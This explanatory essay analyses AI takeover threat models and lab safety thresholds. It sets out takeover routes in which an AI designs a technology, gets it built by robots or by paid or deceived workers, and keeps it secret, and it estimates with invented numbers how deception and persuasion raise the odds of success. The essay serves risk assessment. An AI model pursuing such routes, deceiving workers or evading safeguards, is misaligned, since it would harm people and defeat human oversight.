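Under the policy, a model reaches the Critical level for biology and chemistry if it can help an expert create a dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once somebody connects it to the right equipment.

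Hacking may have been the first area to reach the top level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Yet hacking is one of the abilities missing from the 2026 safety report's table, which is another reason not to treat that table as a checklist.

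#### Disagreement about persuasion

OpenAI's policy changes divided safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised the clearer categories and the greater attention to AI that copies itself or evades safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected strongly to dropping persuasion, and also objected to defending only against moves that somebody can lay out in detail.

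Carter Musheno's definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* is closer to OpenAI's approach. Musheno considers an ability dangerous when it substantially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. This definition is practical because it gives testers something to look for. If a shortage of skilled workers prevents an AI from building a weapon, they should test whether it can recruit them.

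However, an AI that is much better than people at science or strategy might find a path that nobody has thought of, and the objection on LessWrong is strongest for such an AI. The objection matters less for persuasion, because people can already describe many credible ways persuasion could weaken a safeguard, such as by getting the engineer to give away access.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that somebody could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In October 2024 Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion, which the company thought nobody understood well enough yet. Policies like these change often, and a missing threshold doesn't mean a company considers an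 ability harmless.

### When one ability can replace another

A list of abilities an AI could use in a takeover is ambiguous unless it specifies how they fit together. Some would be required together, like flour, water and heat for baking bread, so more of one would not make up for lacking another. Others would be alternatives, like cycling or taking the bus to work, so an AI that lacked one could rely on another.

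A route that relied on new technology might look like this:

a design **and** (robots **or** paid workers **or** deceived workers) **and** (secrecy **or** speed **or** force)

The AI needs the design and at least one option from each pair of brackets. Without paid workers, it can still use robots. But if it has none of the three ways of building the design, it cannot proceed, however good it is at science.

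Persuasion isn't necessary on this route, because robots could do the work. Deception would help an AI both recruit workers and keep the project secret, which may be why so many of the lists include it. By contrast, Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four of RAND's requirements to cause extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against the common mistake of measuring an AI's danger by scoring it from 0 to 1 on each ability and multiplying the scores. A single zero makes the product zero, however high the other scores are, which makes sense only if the AI needs every ability. An AI that scores zero for persistence could still be dangerous, because one action can have lasting effects even if the AI stops running straight afterwards.

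People can also supply abilities that an AI lacks. For cases where a human misuses AI, the same analysis leaves out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, because the human can choose the target, make the plan and keep going. An AI that is useless at strategy might therefore still be very dangerous if a skilled strategist used it.

### An invented example with three steps

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how an ability can matter a great deal without being necessary. All the numbers here are invented.

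Suppose that an AI has decided to take over using a new technology. It has a 30 per cent chance of designing one that would work. If it succeeds, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting the technology built by machines, without human help. If that also succeeds, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving people's response. Its overall chance is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

Now suppose that the AI can get people to help, which raises the chance of production to 70 per cent. Its overall chance becomes

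0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, or 10.5 per cent.

Human help makes the AI three and a half times as likely to succeed. But the AI has a 3 per cent chance without it, so persuasion is not necessary. Some of the other numbers in the table also change.

| Situation | Design | Production | Surviving the response | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| The AI always finds a design that works | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
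| People help to build it | 30% | 70% | 50% | 10.5% |
| People help, but some of them talk | 30% | 70% | 30% | 6.3% |
| The AI always finds a design, and people help | 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

In this example, an AI scientist that never fails is slightly less likely to succeed than a mediocre one with willing helpers. Recruiting people is worthwhile even if it makes the AI more likely to be detected, as long as the chance of surviving the response is at least about 14 per cent.

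The last row shows that science and persuasion can make each other more valuable. Human help adds 7.5 percentage points to the mediocre scientist's chances and 25 points to the perfect scientist's. So even if tests find that an AI's social skills do little harm now, the same skills could do more harm in an AI that is better at science.

The example is unfair to the technology claim in assuming that better science improves only the design. An AI that was better at science might invent something that is also easier to build and harder to stop. If its science raised all three chances to 90 per cent, its overall chance would be 73 per cent without any human help. Anyone who believes that technology alone would be enough has to assume something like this. Doubters usually think that producing the invention or overcoming people's response would stay difficult however clever the design was.

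### Adding up several routes

An AI may have more than one way to take over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three independent routes have chances of 3, 5 and 10 per cent. The chance that all three fail is

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.83.

So the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 17 per cent. Adding the three figures gives 18 per cent, which is slightly too high because it overcounts the cases in which more than one route would have worked.

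If only the 10 per cent route depended on persuasion, blocking it completely would cut the danger by more than half, but the other two routes would still give a chance of almost 8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that somebody tries all three routes and that failing on one doesn't affect the others. Neither assumption is very likely to hold for a single AI, since people who had just defeated an attempted takeover would shut down many computers. An AI that could try only once would choose its best route and have a 10 per cent chance of success. The 17 per cent figure fits better if several unconnected AIs each try a different route at about the same time.

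### How these sums go wrong

Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. People often estimate each step separately instead. This gives the wrong answer when the same thing helps with several steps, as it would if AIs that are good at science are usually good at other things too.

Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is strong at everything and an even chance that it is weak at everything.

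| Kind of AI | Design | Production | Surviving the response | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at everything | 55% | 38% | 80% | 16.7% |
| Weak at everything | 5% | 2% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 20% | 50% | 8.4% |

The average chance of success at each step is the same as in the starting example, but the overall chance is 8.4 per cent instead of 3. This is because an AI that has found a design is probably the strong kind, so its chance of getting the design built is much higher than 20 per cent. Anyone who is unsure whether an AI with one of these abilities would also have the others, and multiplies the averages, will get a figure that is too low.

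Multiplying separate estimates can also make a takeover look too likely. This happens if the technologies that are easiest to build are also the easiest to detect, because an AI that succeeds in building them is then less likely to overcome the human response.

Routes can also be connected. If one good monitoring system would stop all three routes above, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the two less likely routes would work only when the 10 per cent route also worked, and the total would be 10 per cent instead of 17. At the other extreme, no two routes could ever work in the same circumstances, and the total would be 18 per cent.

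#### Too many cautious guesses

Another problem is that underestimates compound when a route is divided into many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each one really has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if the ones before it succeed. The whole plan will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. But someone reluctant to sound too sure might put each step at 80 per cent, which would give the plan only an 11 per cent chance. None of the ten estimates looks unreasonable, but together they make the plan seem less than a fifth as likely to work as it is. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

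The effect is large even with fewer steps. Carlsmith got his original estimate of about 5 per cent by multiplying six probabilities that ranged from 40 to 95 per cent. Raising the highest to 100 per cent and each of the others by ten percentage points would have given almost 13 per cent. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on differences that few people could defend with confidence, though this doesn't show that his figures were too low.

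People who expect a takeover can make the opposite mistake by listing too many routes. If twenty independent routes each have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33 per cent, but it falls below 10 per cent if the true chance of each is half a per cent. It is very hard to tell a 2 per cent chance from a half per cent chance for an event that has never happened.

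One partial remedy is to estimate the overall chance directly as well as step by step. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong, and comparing them may reveal which step or route caused the error. It also helps to calculate the result with a range of numbers. The 3 per cent in the three-step example was invented, so the most useful result is that production limits the AI more than design does, which would hold for any numbers that made production the least likely step.
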